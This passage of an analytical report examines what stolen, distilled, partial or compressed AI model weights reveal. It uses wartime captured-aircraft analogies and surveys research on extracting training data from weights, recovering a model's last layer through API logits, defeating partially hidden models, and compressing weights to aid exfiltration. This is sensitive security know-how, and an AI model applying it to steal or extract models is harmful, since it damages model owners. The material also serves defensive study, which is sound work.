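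Most of the techniques produced gains above 5, and some above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, or under $1 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given performance every eight months, as in the estimate quoted earlier, a gain of 5 is equivalent to about 19 months of progress.

These numbers don't come from the team's own experiments, and one can't multiply them together because different techniques help with different tasks. Developers have since built some of the older techniques into training, such as having the model write out its reasoning, but the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that large gains from the harness are still possible. The owner will keep looking for such gains, so a rival who measures a stolen copy today may underestimate what the owner will get from the same weights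 next year.

### Judging a teacher by its student

A distilled student is much weaker evidence of what the original can do than a copy of the weights is. The student is a different model, so its success or failure at a task doesn't prove that the teacher would do the same, and its scores don't set even a lower bound on the teacher's capabilities.

The student may perform worse than the teacher because it is too small, or because the copier never asked the teacher about some subject. The Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs was very good at competition mathematics and poor at chat. Someone who knew only this student might conclude that R1 was poor at chat too, but the student's own limits or the choice of training examples could explain the weakness.

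A student can also lead people to overestimate its teacher. In OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment, GPT-4 performed much better than the weak model that had taught it, so anyone judging that teacher by its student would have rated it far too highly. The same can happen when a copier trains a student for particular tests. If most of the collected answers solve competition problems, the student's high score on such problems may reflect the copier's choice of prompts as much as the teacher's ability. And people who judge a student by reading its answers may overrate it if it has picked up its teacher's style.

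The copier has better evidence of the teacher's abilities than the student provides. If one of the collected answers contains a correct and original proof, the teacher was able to produce it with whatever harness its owner provides. The copier could also test the teacher directly while the account lasted. Judging the teacher by its student is tempting mainly for people who can download the student but have no access to the teacher.

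### The Akutan Zero, 1942

Armed forces have been trying to judge rivals by captured machines for much longer, sometimes to copy the machines but often just to fight better against them. In the National Security Archive's *From Captured MiGs to Space "Junk"* (2018), James E. David writes that the United States was interested in enemy equipment to learn how it performs and to find countermeasures. Neither aim requires complete knowledge of the equipment. Information from the CIA helped reduce American aircraft losses to the Soviet SA-2 missile over North Vietnam, even though many of the system's technical details were still unknown.

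The Mitsubishi Zero was the Japanese navy's main fighter throughout the Second World War. In 1940 Claire Chennault, an American airman in China, sent home a warning about its performance, but the War Department's analysts dismissed the figures as aerodynamically impossible. Once the United States was at war, its pilots found that the Zero could outmanoeuvre anything they flew. Wrecks from Pearl Harbor showed that it had no armour or self-sealing fuel tanks, but revealed little about how it handled.

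On 4 June 1942 Tadayoshi Koga tried to land his damaged Zero on Akutan Island, Alaska. The wheels sank into wet ground, and the aircraft flipped over and killed him. An American crew spotted it five weeks later, and by 20 September the US Navy had it flying again. Eddie Sanders, a navy test pilot, flew it 24 times in less than four weeks. He found that above 200 knots its controls stiffened and it rolled slowly, especially to the right. The engine also cut out if the pilot pushed the nose down sharply. An American pilot with a Zero behind him could therefore dive away and then roll hard to the right.

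These limits applied to every Zero of that type, and no pilot, however skilled, could keep the engine running in such a dive. A failure in a flight test is therefore firmer evidence of a limit than a model's failure in a clumsy harness. Weaknesses in a stolen model might be shared with the original in a similar way. An input that reliably misleads the copy should also mislead the original, at least until the owner changes the weights or adds a filter. However, the published results somewhat understated what the Zero could do, perhaps because the aircraft had been repaired and its pilots were new to it.

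Historians disagree about how much the capture mattered. Some American aces said that tactics based on the tests had saved their lives. But John Thach devised his "weave", a famous tactic against the Zero, before Pearl Harbor, from reports of how the aircraft had performed in China. The Hellcat, the American fighter that later did so well against the Zero, first flew two weeks before anyone found Koga's aircraft. Much of what people credit to the capture had therefore come from watching the Zero in combat. Testers could not learn from the aircraft how Japanese pilots fought as a group, how well Japan would train their replacements, or how many Zeros Japan would build (about 10,500).

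### The MiG-21, 1968

In August 1966 Munir Radfa, an Iraqi captain, defected to Israel in a Soviet-built MiG-21. In January 1968 Israel agreed to lend the aircraft to the United States. The National Archives' *Throw a Nickel on the Grass and Have a Doughnut* describes a film in which two of the pilots who tested it sum up about 90 days of work and more than 100 flights, many against American aircraft.

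American pilots were already fighting MiG-21s over North Vietnam, so the United States had a fair idea of what to expect. The Air Force Flight Test Center's *January 23, 1968* credits the project with confirming existing data and checking American tactics. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Have Doughnut* (2010), by the former fighter pilot John Lowery, puts more emphasis on what the tests discovered. Below 15,000 feet, violent shaking kept the MiG-21 from going faster than 685 mph, just under the speed of sound. Its engine took 14 seconds to go from idle to full power. The pilots in the film speak of more than a minute to reach take-off power, which may be a different measurement. The MiG-21 could turn more tightly than any major American fighter in Vietnam, but it lost a lot of speed in the turn.

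Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency advised American pilots to stay fast, avoid long turning fights and attack from behind, where the MiG pilot could see very little. They judged the F-4 and F-105D basically superior to the MiG-21. Yet in the late 1960s, according to Lowery, MiG-21s shot down more of these two types than the Americans shot down in return.

The explanation lay mostly outside the aircraft. North Vietnamese ground controllers used radar to guide MiGs in behind the American formations for a single fast attack, after which the pilots could escape into China. American rules also barred attacks on North Vietnam's airfields and main radars. In 80% of North Vietnam's kills, the victims did not know they were under attack. Mock fights over Nevada could hardly reproduce this, since both pilots knew a fight was coming. Radfa's aircraft came without the controllers, who improved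 the MiG-21's results roughly as a good harness improves a model's.

By the end of the war, the US Air Force had shot down 137 MiGs and lost 65 aircraft to MiGs. Lowery gives most of the credit to the airmen but thinks the tests "surely contributed". That is plausible, though the totals cover all types of MiG, and the Americans had also gained better radar coverage of North Vietnam.

### The MiG-25, 1976

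On 6 September 1976 Viktor Belenko, a Soviet lieutenant, landed a MiG-25 at Hakodate in Japan and asked for asylum in the United States. Time's *Intelligence bonanza or bust* reported that the aircraft was reputed to be a "superplane" but that American experts found obsolescent electronics, clumsy riveting, some rust, and a range of 1,200 miles, compared with 2,100 for the F-4. They did admire its two enormous engines.

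The DIA was less surprised. In its report of 24 September, among the papers in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Japan* (1976), analysts noted a radar built with vacuum tubes and "no surprising technological advancements". They had estimated the aircraft's top speed at high altitude at 2.80 times the speed of sound with missiles and 3.0 without, and Belenko gave limits of 2.83 and 3.0. Near the ground, they had assumed a limit of 540 knots, but he reported 640. They thought the higher limit was probably due to the heavy use of steel in the aircraft's skin, a feature that had looked crude. Time called the aircraft an early version, but the DIA dated it to between December 1975 and March 1976 and considered it typical of the newest production.

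The examination had gaps. Belenko had come without the four missiles that a MiG-25 normally carried. According to the CIA's *Former Soviet Pilot Viktor Belenko's Knee Pad Notebook with Flight Data*, Japan limited American access because it worried about its relations with the Soviet Union, and then returned the aircraft to the Soviets in 30 crates. The DIA's second report, in another folder at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, shows that the plan was to run the engines only while the aircraft was tied down. The Americans had also asked to measure how visible the aircraft was to radar and heat-seeking sensors, but there was no time.

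Belenko seems to have known a good deal beyond the mechanics of his aircraft, although Time doubted it. US Air Force reports in the same folder, which appear to come from his debriefing, describe four regiments in one Soviet air army whose pilots were still learning to fly new types, and which might need up to two years to become fully ready for combat. One had begun to switch to the MiG-25 in August 1975, but still lacked its full 36 aircraft and had only five instructors. Flying schools were short of supersonic trainers and had lowered their standards to produce more pilots.

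Tactics made the MiG-21 more dangerous in Vietnam than its test results suggested, while a shortage of trained pilots made the MiG-25 less of a threat than its speed implied. A stolen model could mislead in the same way. From its weights, a thief may learn that it can do something alarming, but not how many processors the owner has to run it on or whether the owner has discovered the ability.

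## What do the weights reveal about how the model was made?

A thief who wants to build a better model than the stolen one needs the training recipe, meaning the data, the settings, the order of the stages and the code. Each training step slightly changes billions of weights, and the stolen file holds only their final values. Many different sequences of steps could have led to much the same values, so nobody can simply run the training backwards. But training leaves traces in the weights, and researchers can read some of them.

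| Part of the recipe | What a holder of the weights can find out |
|---|---|
| Sizes, layer types, number of experts | Nearly everything |
| Which earlier model the developer started from | A clear answer, given the weights of the suspected parent |
| Fine-tuning examples | Some near copies, and substitutes that work almost as well |
| Proportions of different kinds of data | Rough estimates, so far only for small models |
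| Pretraining text | Scattered memorised passages |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks | Some of the questions, but not the software that scored the attempts |
| Data filtering, order of stages, learning rates | Very little so far |
| Failed experiments | Nothing |

### Architecture and ancestry

A thief has to work out the architecture to run the model, and the architecture can be valuable in itself. If the developer invented a better kind of attention layer, the layer's tensors are in the file, and the thief can use the same layer in their next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. The thief won't know whether the layer made the model more accurate or only cheaper to run, or which alternatives the developer rejected.

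Language models can already extract some information from another model's weights. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of three small language models, one trained on Python code, one on English and one on Japanese written in Latin letters. Kundu removed the layers that connect the network to characters and barred Claude from running the rest. In all 15 attempts, Claude found the attention head that copies repeated text, which Kundu had identified separately by running the full models. But when Kundu asked which language each model had learned, Claude answered "English" all 15 times.

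Takehi and colleagues, whose study Kundu was repeating, got six correct answers out of six from GPT-6 Astra on similar networks, so the failure may be partly due to Claude. A thief would also have an easier task, since anyone who can run a stolen model can quickly see which languages it knows. Worryingly, Claude seems to have defaulted to the kind of data most models are trained on. It did this again with three image generators that drew circles, squares or triangles, which it mistook for generators of handwritten digits in 11 of 21 attempts. A thief who asks an AI model to work out from the weights how a stolen model was trained may just get a description of how most models are trained.

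Weights are much better evidence of ancestry. Training starts from random numbers, and two models that start from different ones end up with their internal units in unrelated orders, even if they learn from the same data. Fine-tuning hardly disturbs the order. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) therefore tested for shared ancestry by pairing each unit in one model with the most similar unit in another and checking whether the paired units were in the same positions. Among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, they correctly identified all 69 pairs of related models. In a separate test, they confirmed that the leaked model miqu derives from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2.

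The team's second test still works if someone has shuffled the units or changed the architecture. It matched each layer of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B to the layer it came from in the larger Llama 3.1 8B. If a developer has built a secret model on a public one, a thief can use such tests to identify the public model and then download it for free.

The tests can't detect distillation, because a student whose training starts from its own random weights counts as independent of its teacher. A model's outputs can also show that it was derived from another model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compared the answers of more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. It identified 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the models it flagged as derived were. Such testing is more useful to an owner looking for unlicensed copies than to a thief.

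### Working back to the training data

A model's weights are too small to contain all of its training text. The pretraining text for OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, is 22.4 terabytes. At two bytes per weight, the version with 13 billion weights takes up 26 gigabytes, so the text is about 860 times larger. Models do memorise some passages, and since 2021 researchers have extracted many of them by having models generate text freely and checking the output against known text. These passages show that particular documents were in the training data, but not how the developer chose the rest.

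Fine-tuning sets are far smaller, often under a gigabyte, and the changes they cause are easier to isolate if the thief has the model from both before and after. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives the direction in which fine-tuning moved the model. Any other text would also push the model in some direction, and the thief can calculate this push without doing the training. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, searched a large collection of public text for the set B that maximises

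Σ push(x) · (weights after − weights before), over all texts x in B

A high total means that the chosen texts together push the model the way the real data did. The team then trained a fresh copy on 1,000 chosen texts and compared it with one trained on 1,000 random texts and one trained on the real 10,000 examples. The first three rows below give accuracy, and the last two give perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

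| Model and task | Random texts | Chosen texts | Real data | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, news topics | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% | 64% |
| GPT-2 medium, encyclopedia topics | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% | 41% |
| GPT-2 medium, film reviews | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, web text | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 | 78% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, web text | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 | 77% |

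In the classification tasks, the fine-tuned model labelled both the random and the chosen texts, so the gain comes from better selection. But the chosen texts were substitutes for the real examples, and hardly more similar to them than random texts were. On the news task, the team's measure of distance from the real data fell only from 1.11 to 1.07, whereas a set containing only real examples would have scored 0.685. For the smaller Llama, simply taking the texts with the highest likelihood gave 2.63, almost as good as the elaborate method.

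The set-up also made the thief's task easier. No text was longer than 64 tokens, and the method assumes that the thief knows how the developer updated the weights and for how many steps. Above all, it needs the base model, which a thief who has taken only the final version of a closed model doesn't have.

A more recent method estimates how much of each kind of data a model was trained on. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models, BERT and GPT-2 small, on 40 mixtures of each of four datasets. They blended the weights from before and after fine-tuning in 15 proportions to stand in for the missing stages of training, then measured how strongly sample texts of each kind pushed the weights towards those of the final model. They trained a small network on examples with known mixtures to turn these measurements into estimates.

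The best estimates of each category's share of the training data were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2. A guess of equal shares would have been off by 15.4 for either model, so the method removed about 70% of the error for BERT but only about a third for GPT-2. Huang's team also knew the list of categories and could draw samples from the same source as the training data. Someone studying a stolen frontier model would have to guess the categories first, and the model might be thousands of times larger than BERT or GPT-2.

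*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey from April 2026, describes two other ways to estimate a data mixture. The first uses the tokenizer and a few samples of each kind of text, which the survey reports are enough to approximately reconstruct the mixture used to build the tokenizer. This works because developers usually give common strings of characters their own tokens, so a tokenizer built on a lot of code has many tokens for code. However, the developer may have trained the model itself on a different mixture. The second starts from the proportions of different kinds of text that the model generates.

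### Getting a model to repeat its lessons

A more direct way to get at the later training data is to prompt a chat model with only the marker that opens the user's turn. Developers usually add this marker to the training text only after pretraining. The model then writes a question of its own, and often an answer too. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, did this a million times with OLMo 2 13B and compared the results with the model's published fine-tuning examples.

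Few of the samples matched the training data word for word. In one case the model reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic problem but changed the incorrect answers. Software that compares strings of characters scored the pair at 0.70 and would have missed the match, while software that compares meaning scored it at 0.99. Comparing by meaning showed that at least ten times as much of the data had leaked as comparing strings did. The model was more likely to repeat examples that came in many versions or resembled material from earlier stages of training.

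Barbero's team then fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted examples. The model scored 78.5% on a set of school maths problems, against 73.8% for a copy trained on the real data. It did worse than the copy on a harder maths test (17.1% against 20.8%) and on following precise instructions (50.3% against 66.2%). The team had used another strong model, Gemini 2.5, to filter and process the extracted examples, which may have helped.

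More surprisingly, the method also worked on models trained with reinforcement learning, which does not directly train them to reproduce the questions. Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open model that learned to reason this way, wrote out some of its training questions word for word. The team also trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 57,000 public questions, extracted 57,000 questions from it, and trained a fresh copy on those. The copy recovered most of the performance on four maths benchmarks.

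It is unclear how much of that was due to the extracted questions. Even rewards unrelated to correct answers have raised the scores of some open-weight models. Barbero's team compared only these two models, so we don't know how well a third model trained on 57,000 unrelated maths questions would have done. Maths is also a convenient case, because the scorer needs only a question and its answer. A task such as repairing a large program requires the program, a simulated computer and a set of tests, and a thief is unlikely to recover all of those by prompting.

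The attack doesn't work directly on closed models, because the company's software inserts the markers itself. A thief running the stolen weights controls the markers, so they would not face this obstacle.

### What leaves little trace

It is hard to infer how the developer filtered the training data, because filtering mainly determines what the model never saw. A thief may notice that the model writes clean code but be unable to tell which of many possible rules the developer used to discard bad code. Abandoned experiments are also hard to infer. If a team tried 30 learning rates and trained the final model with one, the file contains nothing about the other 29.

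The order of training data leaves a trace in a model, because models retain late material better than early material. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* to test whether one model descends from another. They checked whether the suspect model predicted the original developer's later training texts better than the earlier ones. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models, and in all but six cases the probability of so strong a pattern arising by chance was at most about one in 100 million.

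But the test requires the training texts in their original order, which the owner has but a thief would not. Nobody seems to have shown how to recover the order from the weights alone. Since the weights evidently contain that information in some form, better tools might reveal more about how the model was made.

### Rebuilding DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025, along with a paper describing how it had made the model. Outsiders therefore had everything a thief of the weights would have, plus the paper. But DeepSeek did not release the training data or code. A contributor to *DeepSeek-R1*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, could not find the code used to filter the data and train the model, and called that code the "secret sauce".

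Hugging Face's post *Open-R1* announced a project to rebuild the missing pieces in three steps. The first was to collect reasoning from R1 and use it to reproduce the small models that DeepSeek had distilled. The second was to repeat the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, an earlier version, which would require large new sets of problems in maths, reasoning and code. The third was to take a base model through both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

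The project did produce useful data. Skila's *huggingface/open-r1* lists a collection of 220,000 worked maths solutions and another for competitive programming. But one of the post's authors stressed in the comments that it was "not a claim that we've reproduced R1 yet". In May 2026, sixteen months after R1's release, Hugging Face's *Open R1*, the project's own page, still described a "work in progress". By then the code had been idle for months, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. The team may have lost interest as newer models came out, so this doesn't prove that the job was too hard.

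Other groups worked faster but had narrower aims. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of these efforts, says they reached "comparable performance" with similar training procedures and fully open data. Such projects could start from an existing base model, as Open-Reasoner-Zero did with Qwen 2.5, instead of repeating the pretraining of R1, which has 671 billion weights. They reproduced the gain in reasoning, measured mostly by tests with checkable answers.

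The paper probably contributed more to this speed than the weights did. R1's weights let anyone generate reasoning to train on and check results against the original, but the paper described which method to try. A thief who stole R1 before publication would have seen that it reasons at length without knowing how DeepSeek trained it to do so. The R1 replications are therefore weak evidence of how fast a thief could work out a training method from weights alone.

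### Could a thief simply ask the model?

Banerjee argues that if OpenAI had trained a model on its internal documents, its trade secrets would be in the weights, and a thief could get them out by prompting the model. The same would be true of a model that kept learning while the company's staff used it. He gives no example. A reader objected under his post that such secrets do not come out of current models, and doubted that the documents are in their training data.

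The extraction experiments make the idea plausible but do not test it. They suggest that a model would be most likely to repeat something that appeared often in training, such as a standard procedure copied into hundreds of internal pages. A single memo about a failed run would be much harder to recover. A company would also have good reason to keep such documents out of any model it sells, since customers could ask for them too. Banerjee's scenario is more plausible for a model that only the company's staff use.

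Even then, the thief would have trouble telling a real secret from an invented one, because a model can produce a believable training recipe from published papers. Getting the same answer many times would not prove it true, as Claude's 15 answers of "English" show. The thief could test the recipe on a small model, but that takes processors and skilled staff. Banerjee himself thinks that anyone who manages to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the secrets too.

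### One model or the means to build many

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish between stealing weights and stealing algorithmic insights. Stolen weights let the thief use one model immediately. An insight doesn't provide a model, but the thief can apply it to successive generations of models and adapt it to different hardware. The researchers therefore consider some insights more strategically valuable than any single model.

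This holds only if the recipient has enough computing power, data and engineering talent to use the insight. A thief without these could still sell the insight to someone who has them, or use it to fix one weakness. The RAND team cites DeepSeek as an example of what good methods can do, because its models competed with leading American ones after far less training computation. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million for its final training run, but that excluded earlier research, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

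A thief who obtained every new insight but no new processors would also miss the larger of two sources of progress. The halving of the necessary computation every eight months, mentioned earlier, amounts to roughly a threefold gain each year, while Brass-Gershovich's team cites an estimate that developers increase the actual computation about fivefold each year.

RAND does not count raw datasets as insights, so its distinction leaves out training data that a thief might get from the weights. Barbero's team recovered useful training examples from finished models. Such examples are of very little use to a group that only wants to run the stolen model, but a rival developer with its own base model and processors could train on them at once, without learning how the owner chose them.

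## How much can be recovered from part of the weights or from numerical outputs?

The cases so far involve theft of the complete weights, but a leak can be partial. An outsider may get only some of the layers, or a copy so heavily compressed that it needs repair. Until 2024, ordinary customers could also work out one layer of some commercial models using only the numbers returned with the models' answers.

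### How logits expose the last layer

A transformer turns the text it has received into a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. The length of this list is the model's width. The last layer is a grid of weights, W, with one row for every token in the vocabulary and one column for every number in the hidden state. Multiplying the two gives the logits:

logits = W · h

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. Meta's original LLaMA models, for example, have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192. The last layer therefore turns a short list of numbers into a long one, and the long list can't vary in more independent ways than the short one.

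Take a toy model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 3). Three prompts might give these results:

| Prompt | Hidden state | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0, 5 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5, 0 |
| C | (5, 5) | 5, 5, 10, 5, 10 |

An outsider sees only the last column. The logits for C are twice those for A plus those for B, and the logits for any further prompt will also be some mixture of A's and B's, so the outsider can conclude that the width is two. With a real model, the outsider collects lists of logits until each new list is a mixture of the earlier ones. If that happens after 2,048 lists, the width is 2,048. Rounding errors keep the match from being exact, so researchers look for a sharp drop in how much new lists add, rather than a drop to exactly zero.

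The outsider can also write down a version of the layer itself, by using the logits for A and B as its two columns. Its rows are (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4), (0, 5) and (5, 0). This grid gives the right logits for C if the hidden state is (2, 1) instead of (5, 5). It equals the true W multiplied by a 2 × 2 grid G that the outsider doesn't know. The logits can't reveal G, because

W · h = (W · G) · (G⁻¹ · h)

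for every G that has an inverse. The outsider has the layer "up to a linear transformation", which means that its numbers are right only in an unknown system of coordinates.

### What two teams found

Commercial providers did not return complete lists of logits. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that combining these two features was enough to reconstruct the complete list. They tried the method on five OpenAI models with the company's permission.

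| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct but asked the team not to publish the last two. For ada and babbage, the recovered weights differed from the real ones by less than 0.0007 on average. The team measured this after using the real weights to line up the two grids. An outsider without those weights would not have known G.

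Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 lists from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose a power of two and corrupted lists can only raise the count. The guess is reasonable, but readers could not check it against the gpt-3.5-turbo figures from Carlini's team, which had agreed to keep them private.

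After Carlini's team reported the problem, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive. The team had suggested preventing customers from adjusting scores and reading log-probabilities in the same request, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. It also suggested adding fake dimensions to the last layer, and used this to make GPT-2 Small, whose width is 768, look like a model of width 1,024. A width that a rival measures today may therefore be fake.

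### What one layer is worth

The last layer of the largest LLaMA model has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the model's 65 billion. The share is nearly 2% in the smallest LLaMA model, and it would be about 0.1% in a trillion-weight model with a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,000.

The layer can't run alone, because it needs the hidden state that all the earlier layers produce. In the toy example, the outsider has a grid that turns two numbers into five logits, but doesn't know which two numbers to put in for a new prompt. A rival also couldn't simply attach the layer to another model, because that model's hidden states would have different meanings.

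The width gives a clue to the model's size. Most known transformers with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion weights, so Finlayson and colleagues thought that gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about that many for each token. They added that its total could be much higher if it was built from many "experts".

Customers can also use the logits to check on a provider. Each model's logits stay within their own small region of all possible lists, and this region moves when the last layer changes. If the logits change but the region doesn't, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. The same test can expose a company that sells someone else's open-weight model as its own. Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers might do well to keep allowing such checks, since knowing the width would not help a competitor improve its own model. That seems right.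 Complete lists of probabilities are probably more useful to a copier for training a student than for recovering the last layer.

Later work recovered more about the last layer but did not recover the layers before it. Most models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer, so every hidden state lies on a sphere. The last layer stretches and turns that sphere into an ellipse with as many dimensions as the model's width. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) fitted such an ellipse to the outputs of a model with a million weights and a width of 64. They recovered how the layer stretches, turns and shifts its input, which removes much of the uncertainty about G.

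The computation needed for the fit grows with the sixth power of the model's width. A model of width 4,096 would therefore take 64⁶ (about 69 billion) times as much computation as one of width 64, and over 260,000 times as many requests. The team considers this infeasible for commercial models with known methods. To recover layers before the last one, an outsider would have to undo the network's non-linear steps, and Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for that.

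### Files with missing layers

Pruning experiments, in which researchers delete layers from a model to make it cheaper to run, give some idea of what a thief could do with most, but not all, of the model file.

Each layer of a transformer takes a list of numbers x, adds a correction f(x), and passes x + f(x) to the next layer. When the correction is small, removing the layer barely changes the next layer's input. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) found this to be true of many of a network's later layers, though not the very last one. They removed blocks of these layers from models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights, joined the ends, and briefly trained the result on ordinary web text to repair the join.

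Llama 2 70B could lose up to about half of its 80 layers with little effect on its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When more layers were removed, its score dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came after removing 45–55% of the layers in the Llama 2 family, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) also reports that models differ in how many layers they can lose, but describes its evidence as suggestive.

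MMLU scores understate the damage from removing layers, however. Llama 2 70B got worse at grade-school maths problems and a test of common sense as soon as Gromov's team removed any layers. The damage is greater still in models trained to reason at length. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Qwen3-8B and from s1.1-7B, a smaller reasoning model. Qwen3-8B's MMLU score declined only gradually, but its score on the 2024 AIME competition problems fell sharply after they removed a single layer and was near zero once they had removed a tenth of the layers.

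The damaged models often began correctly and then repeated themselves. In one AIME problem, s1.1-7B with one layer missing found the right prime number, 17, and then repeated the same statement about what 17 divides until it reached its length limit. Letting the models reason at greater length stopped helping once two or three layers were missing from Qwen3-8B, or two from s1.1-7B. Even with many attempts at each problem, the damaged models did not match the intact ones.

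Wang's team tried to repair the models by fine-tuning them on up to 10,000 worked maths solutions. This helped most when two or three layers were missing, but even then the models performed far worse than the originals. Much longer training might work, though the team thinks it would probably need the original pretraining data.

The two teams' explanations differ slightly. Gromov and colleagues' pruned model held up on a version of MMLU in which it wrote out its reasoning. They therefore suspected that the later layers matter for reasoning itself, rather than for writing many tokens before an answer. But the intact model scored only about 43% on that version, compared with 69% when it answered directly, so it had less accuracy to lose. The reasoning in Wang's tests also ran to thousands of tokens, which gives an early mistake far more chances to spoil the result.

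A thief with a damaged file might do worse than these researchers, who chose which layers to delete, because the thief can't choose what is missing. If an early layer is gone, every later one receives the wrong input, and early layers usually make larger corrections. But a thief could try to fill the gap, while the researchers only connected the layers on either side of it.

### Filling the gap with a public model

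Recovering the missing weights can be easy if the model's owner built it on a public model. The evidence comes from attempts to protect models that run on customers' devices. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the device's owner cannot read. Running a whole neural network there can be about 50 times slower, so designers proposed running only the most sensitive part inside it and the rest outside.

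Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, tested five such designs on image classifiers. They took a public model with the same architecture, replaced its weights with the private model's exposed weights, and kept the public weights for the hidden part. They then trained this hybrid on the private model's answers to a set of pictures less than 1% the size of the private model's training set. The table gives the results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The last column shows where each result falls between that of a copy made with no private weights (0%) and that of a copy made with all of them (100%).

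| What stayed hidden | Accuracy of the copy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 15.4% | 0% |
| The last layer | 70.1% | 83% |
| The largest 1% of the weights | 74.8% | 90% |
| The first four layers | 78.0% | 95% |
| The non-linear steps, with the other weights scrambled | 78.5% | 95% |
| A random 20% of the layers | 79.3% | 96% |
| Nothing | 81.6% | 100% |

Across three networks and four sets of pictures, the copies made against these designs were on average 3.8 to 4.3 times as accurate as a copy made with everything hidden, compared with 4.3 times for a copy made with nothing hidden. The designs protected the model better in a few cases. When the team attacked an older network, AlexNet, on another set of pictures, the copy was 37.6% accurate with 20% of the layers hidden and 76.6% accurate with nothing hidden.

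The public model helps so much because the owner made the private model by fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, so the public version of a hidden layer is close to the private version and already fits the layers around it. A short round of training can correct most of the remaining difference. The last layer may have been harder to replace in the ResNet18 test because a public classifier's last layer sorts pictures into different categories.

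Zhang and colleagues concluded that owners were dividing their models into hidden and exposed parts too late, after private training had changed every layer, so that every exposed layer revealed some of what the model had learned from it. They proposed leaving the public model unchanged and exposed, training small additional pieces on the private data, and hiding all of those pieces. On average, copies of models protected this way were only 1.23 times as accurate as copies made with everything hidden.

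These results come from image classifiers that are small by today's standards. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) calls it impractical to run a whole state-of-the-art large language model in protected hardware, and describes a shift from hiding layers to scrambling the exposed weights. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) reports breaking one published scrambling scheme.

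The lesson carries over only to language models with a public parent. Someone who had stolen three-quarters of the layers of miqu, the leaked Mistral model, could have used them to identify its parent, Llama 2, and taken the missing layers from Llama 2. A frontier model trained from random initial weights has no such parent. Another company's model may have layers of the same size, but its internal units are in an unrelated order, so its layers would fit no better than random ones. The thief would have to train the missing layers from scratch. That should cost much less than training the whole model, since the other layers are already trained, but none of these experiments tested it on a large reasoning model.

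### Compressed copies

A thief may also get every layer, but with the weights rounded to fewer bits. The rounding can go well below the usual 4 or 8 bits if the thief spends time repairing the model before using it.

In January 2026, Brown, Rivera and colleagues, in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed two open-weight models from Alibaba, then trained them further to recover lost performance. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. The last column shows how much of the original model's lead over guessing the compressed model kept.

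| Model | Bits per weight | Size relative to the 16-bit original | MMLU | Lead over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | 100% | 56.5% | 100% |
| | 2.03 | 13% | 55.5% | 97% |
| | 1.15 | 7% | 54.9% | 95% |
| | 0.58 | 4% | 48.4% | 74% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | 100% | 70.5% | 100% |
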